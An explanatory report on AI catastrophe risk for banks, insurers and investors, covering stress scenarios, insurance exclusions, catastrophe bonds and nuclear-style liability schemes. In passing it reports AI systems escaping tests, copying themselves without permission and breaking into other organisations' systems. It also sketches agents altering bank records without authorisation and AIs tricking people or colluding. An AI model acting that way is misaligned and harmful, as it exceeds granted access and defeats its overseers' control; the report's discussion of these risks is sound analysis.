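The Bank of England's market scenario begins when investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, which could happen without AI harming anyone. AI could also cause serious harm while meeting every commercial expectation. If a criminal used a model to break into twenty banks, the attack would demonstrate the model's capabilities and might increase demand for AI security tools. An investor who prepares only for an AI market crash could therefore be unprepared for this kind of attack.

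A safety event could nevertheless set off the crash. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey has warned that AI investment threatens financial stability if returns disappoint or public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). An accident could do both. For example:

1. A model helps someone carry out a deadly attack, and governments halt the training of more powerful ones.
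2. Investors lower their forecasts and stop providing new money to AI developers.
3. The developers can't pay for all the computing power they have ordered.
4. Their suppliers lose revenue and write down their stakes in the developers.
5. Lenders to data centres lose tenants, and funds that borrowed to buy AI shares have to sell.

Across the 14 deals in the IMF review, suppliers would lose $420 billion of expected revenue if developers failed to honour 30% of their commitments. If the equity also lost half its value and the debt a fifth, investors and lenders would lose $280 billion. Adding the two figures would overstate the damage, because the lost revenue is one of the reasons the equity and debt fall in value.

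Policymakers would also find it harder to respond than after an ordinary crash. A central bank can cut interest rates and lend to funds that need cash, but it can't restore a payment system that attackers have disabled. A government is also unlikely to lift a halt on training just because share prices have fallen. A tester who starts from the accident should therefore assume a slower recovery than one who starts from disappointing profits.

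### Whether to test for loss of control

The Bank of England's published AI scenarios don't include loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people struggle to stop them. Investors cause the trouble in the valuation scenario and malicious people in the cyber scenarios. Vamvakidis and Wu don't include loss of control among their three main risks either.

The Bank of England wrote in November that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Its July report cited a finding by the evaluator METR that the leading agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means to run copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. Anthropic has told investors that its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

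There are good reasons to leave the scenario out. Nobody can say how large the shock would be, and the possibilities run from a corrupted database to human extinction, against which extra capital would be useless. Passing the test could also give false comfort, and staff who spent months on it would have less time for cyberattacks that are already happening. Regulators usually ask firms to prepare for "severe but plausible" events, and many bankers would call this one implausible.

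A stress test can be useful without a forecast, so the difficulty of sizing the shock is a weaker objection than it seems. Regulators could choose a limited event that markets would survive. In one such scenario, AI agents from one developer, working inside many banks, change records without authorisation. The developer withdraws the model for two weeks, and for several days nobody knows which records are wrong.

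Much of this scenario resembles a cyberattack, but it justifies a separate test because banks may have to investigate without their usual tools. The Bank of England expects that financial firms may come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and fix flaws in their software. Those developers' models would help defend against an ordinary attack, but banks would have to shut them down if the models themselves were at fault. A regulator could test now whether each bank can switch off its AI agents, keep making payments without them, and rebuild its records from copies the agents could not reach.

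## Insuring against AI catastrophe

A bank that has worked out what a rogue AI agent could cost it may want to insure against that loss. Insurers can offer cover cheaply when they insure many independent losses, can estimate how likely each one is, and know the most they could have to pay. An AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions, though everyday AI failures meet them in part.

### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to insure

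Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year, give or take 10, and $130 million would cover the claims in almost any year. Each company would pay a premium of slightly more than $10,000, before the insurer's running costs.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that makes them all fail together. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to be able to pay them all at once. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each company's premium rises to about $90,000, nearly nine times the price for the same cover against the same chance of loss.

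Insurers also have few past losses to use in estimating the probability or typical cost of a loss. The AI-related losses that CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Customers know much more about their own use of AI than insurers do, so those with the riskiest uses may be the most eager to buy cover.

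In the prospectus passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The warning is easy to believe, even though companies lose little by issuing one. S&P Global expects insurers to struggle to cover even the largest data centres in full, because a single site can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, and a pandemic could cost far more.

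The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries about insurability are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbot errors and faulty hiring software. Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent for catastrophes, because it took about 20 years to mature and insurers could learn from large breaches during that time.

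### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Verisk's subsidiary ISO writes the standard policy wording that most US insurers use. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. One exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026).

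The form defines generative AI to include any model trained on data that can create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. Most engineers wouldn't call that generative AI, but an insurer could argue that a "pass" result is a response. The manufacturer might not know whether it was covered until a court decided.

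Some insurers have gone further, including W.R. Berkley, which has proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. More than 60 insurers had asked state regulators for AI exclusions by the summer, and regulators have approved most of these requests. Insurers may still choose not to use the approved wording. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use such exclusions.

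Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that interest in the exclusions was still growing in July. That month, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state that they cover AI, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions.

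Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover, in small amounts:

| Insurer | What it covers | Most it pays per customer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed standard | Varies by contract | The system's accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | $25 million | The customer's AI system |
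| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million | Certification against AIUC's own standard, with outside tests every quarter |

For safety, these audits are the most promising part of the market, because a customer has to let someone test its system before it can buy cover. But AIUC both wrote the standard and sells the insurance. If it loses customers to a less demanding rival, it will be tempted to make the tests easier.

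The largest developers need far more cover than this. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount. $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and Semafor reported that Anthropic was due to pay part of that settlement from its own funds.

### Estimating losses from one shared model

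Property insurers estimate their losses from a hurricane by drawing its path on a map and adding up the losses on the insured buildings along it. An insurer could do the same for AI by assuming that one widely used model fails. Suppose the insurer has 20,000 business customers, 40% of them use the model, 5% of those make a claim, and the average claim is $2 million. The loss is 20,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $800 million. If 70% use the model, the loss is $1.4 billion.

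Insurers rarely know that percentage. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025. It concluded that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, and that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. Boards at Lloyd's nevertheless ranked AI as their second-biggest risk, after geopolitics.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have the same problem on a larger scale. They normally spread risk by covering many insurers in many countries, but this doesn't help much if those insurers' customers all use the same few models. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet found a credible price for this risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that limited access to the most capable models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

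AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that never mention AI, known as silent cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says this exposure is concentrated in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors policies. One AI failure could therefore produce claims on all four at once, and an insurer that models each type of policy separately would miss that risk.

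### How a catastrophe bond would work

Investors in shares and bonds have much more capital than insurers do. A catastrophe bond lets them take on part of a disaster risk directly, and insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. For an AI developer that wanted $500 million of cover, it would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the money.
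2. Investors buy $500 million of bonds from this company, which puts the money in safe assets such as Treasury bills.
3. Each year investors receive the interest on those assets plus a payment from the developer, called the spread.
4. If a defined disaster (the trigger) happens, the company releases some or all of the $500 million to pay for the damage, and investors lose that amount.
5. If no trigger happens before the bond ends, investors get their $500 million back.

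The money is there before the disaster, so victims don't depend on an insurer surviving it.

Suppose the trigger has a 1% chance of happening each year and would use up the whole $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If investors want three times that, the developer pays $15 million a year, or 3% of the cover. If better safety work halves the probability, and investors believe it, the cost falls to $7.5 million a year.

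Investors may want more than three times the expected loss. Hurricanes barely affect the stock market, but an AI disaster could make investors poorer just as they lost money on the bond. In the earlier example of a survivable disaster, a dollar was worth 7.7 times as much as usual. Investors who expected the bond to be triggered during that disaster would want about $38 million a year instead of $15 million.

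In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose bonds of this kind for AI developers. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a total yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the cover, or five to seven times the expected loss. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

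Reti and Weil would reward safety by tying part of each developer's payment to a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score that independent evaluators would give the developer's safety practices. Investors wouldn't buy unless developers published risk measures and accepted outside audits.

The bond's financial reward would be tiny for the largest developers. If a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose half its value in the disaster, then by the earlier formula for valuing safety work, cutting the yearly probability from 1% to 0.5% is already worth up to $3.75 billion a year to its shareholders. The bond adds $7.5 million, or 0.2% of that, which won't persuade a developer that doesn't respond to the larger sum. For a company worth $10 billion, the same reduction is worth $25 million a year to shareholders, so the extra $7.5 million would matter.

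The bonds might do more good by giving outsiders a price to watch. If the spread on one developer's bond doubled while the others stayed flat, regulators and customers would have reason to ask why. Reti and Weil suggest that even a failure to sell would be informative, because it could mean the risk is higher than developers assumed. It could also mean investors didn't understand the contract.

#### Choosing a trigger

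The hardest part of the contract is deciding when it pays. Reti and Weil discuss three possibilities:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | Closely matches what the developer owes | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of resources above a threshold | Pays quickly | The event may not match the damage |
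| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | A careless developer shares the cost with careful ones |

The cover can be much less useful if the measurable event that triggers payment is poorly matched to the damage. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, but the measurable event accompanies only six in ten catastrophes. The event also has a 0.4% chance each year of happening without serious damage. The bond still has a 1% chance of paying, so it still costs $15 million, but four in ten payouts come when there is little damage, and victims get nothing from the bond in four out of ten catastrophes.

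Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm by AI. One reader of their article asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if AIs from different laboratories worked together. Another objected that there would be no courts in the catastrophes that worry people most.

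Disputes over contract wording can last for years even when nobody doubts that the damage happened. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024. An AI bond with vague terms could leave victims waiting just as long for payment.

### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

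The main argument for making insurance compulsory is that limited liability gives a developer little reason to buy cover for damage greater than the value of its assets. Under a compulsory scheme, the developer would pay premiums to cover part of the harm that now falls on other people, and the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's safety.

The United States did something similar for nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how private companies were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could ruin them. Insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system that now has three layers. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a shared pool. The federal government backs both layers. In return, the law caps liability for radiation damage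 at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear industry's liability and insurance rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would have strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and exclusive liability, so victims would claim only against the developer. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it. Trout expects insurers to model the risk, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's.

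AIUC suggests that private insurers could cover about $500 million and an industry pool could cover a sum in the low tens of billions. Suppose the pool is $30 billion and a disaster costs $200 billion. Insurers and developers would pay $30.5 billion, and taxpayers would bear the other $169.5 billion, or the victims would if the government didn't pay. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected uncovered loss is about $170 million a year. If the government promises to cover that loss and charges nothing, it gives AI developers a hidden subsidy.

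The cap might even reduce what a rich developer has to pay. It mattered less for an electric utility that could never have paid for a major accident anyway, but a developer worth more than a trillion dollars might be able to pay well over $30 billion, even after its shares had collapsed. Legislators could avoid this reduction by requiring insurance up to a limit and leaving the developer liable for everything above it.

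The shared pool also has a weakness, because AI has few developers to split the bill. The nuclear industry spreads it across about a hundred reactors, whose operators pay into the pool only after an accident. Under the same system, five AI developers would owe $6 billion each. If the one at fault were bankrupt, the other four would owe $7.5 billion each, soon after the accident had reduced their own value and made it harder for them to borrow. AI developers would therefore probably have to pay into the pool in advance.

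CSIS also points out that a reactor has a known location and one federal agency supervising it, whereas thousands of businesses in every industry may have built the same AI model into their products. It therefore wants Congress to define a qualifying AI disaster before one happens, and to delay the federal layer until there are enough data to set its size.

### Objections to relying on insurance

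Nobody knows the right premium. If the yearly probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the $500 million bond should cost between $1.5 million and $30 million at three times the expected loss. Victims would receive the $500 million even if the premium was wrong. Using premiums to reward safety is harder, because insurers would need to know which developers are safer and by how much.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. According to CSIS, a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers more secure. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may even have encouraged more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents, which would at least give insurers some data on losses.

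Frontier AI may suit insurers better, since there are only a few developers to inspect. An author who works for AIUC argues, in a piece published by LawAI, that an insurer covering all of them would also gain whenever safety work at one protected the others. But an insurer with only five possible customers can't easily turn one away.

Governments may also rescue the victims of a huge disaster whether or not anyone was insured. Developers who expect this have less reason to buy cover, which strengthens the case for making it compulsory. The government could charge a yearly fee for its own layer of cover, as it would for any other guarantee. AIUC warns in its report that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, created after the September 11 attacks, is in practice a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness.

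No contract can pay after extinction, so an insurer has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Trout's proposal partly addresses this by including events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. But if such a near miss did little damage, the insurer would owe little. Insurance could still lower the risk of extinction if safeguards that prevent a $10 billion accident also prevent worse ones. But developers would get no discount for measures that help only against extinction.

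### Judging a company's cover

An investor should work out who would pay for a specific loss, because the total on a company's insurance certificate can be misleading. The table shows this for two imaginary companies, in millions of dollars. One uses an AI agent whose errors cost the company's customers $80 million. The other is an AI developer that owes $2 billion.

| Who pays | Company using AI | AI developer |
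|---|---|---|
| General liability insurer, with an AI exclusion | 0 | 0 |
| Other outside insurers | 25 | 300 |
| AI supplier, under its contract | 2 | – |
| The company's own insurance subsidiary | 0 | 500 |
| The company's other funds | 53 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **80** | **2,000** |

AI developers usually cap what they owe a business customer at the last 12 months of fees, except for some copyright claims. Under such a cap, a company that spends $2 million a year on a model can recover at most $2 million from the developer if the model fails, however large the loss.

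OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up an insurance subsidiary, known as a captive. A captive can ensure that a company sets funds aside, but it adds no outside money. The company bears the captive's losses, so in the table the developer's shareholders bear $1.7 billion of the $2 billion. If a captive buys reinsurance, only the reinsured part counts as outside cover.

Exclusions take more work to find, because a company may have five or six policies and renew each at a different time. An investor should ask whether each one covers AI explicitly, excludes it or doesn't mention it. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may still not pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

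Coverage can also depend on how a cyber policy defines "user". In July an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security chiefs have since been advised to check the definition in their policies, because a policy that covers only the acts of employees and contractors may not cover those of an AI agent.

A developer may also have promised to cover other companies' losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit and rising costs for directors' insurance. If claims under an unlimited indemnity exceed the developer's insurance, shareholders bear the excess until the company runs out of money, and customers bear the rest.

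In a valuation, only insurance from outside the company reduces L, the share of the company's value that an accident would destroy. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, $300 million of cover lowers L by 0.02 percentage points, which an analyst can ignore. For a company worth $200 million that uses AI agents, a $25 million policy lowers L by up to 12.5 points, so the policy's exclusions are worth reading closely.
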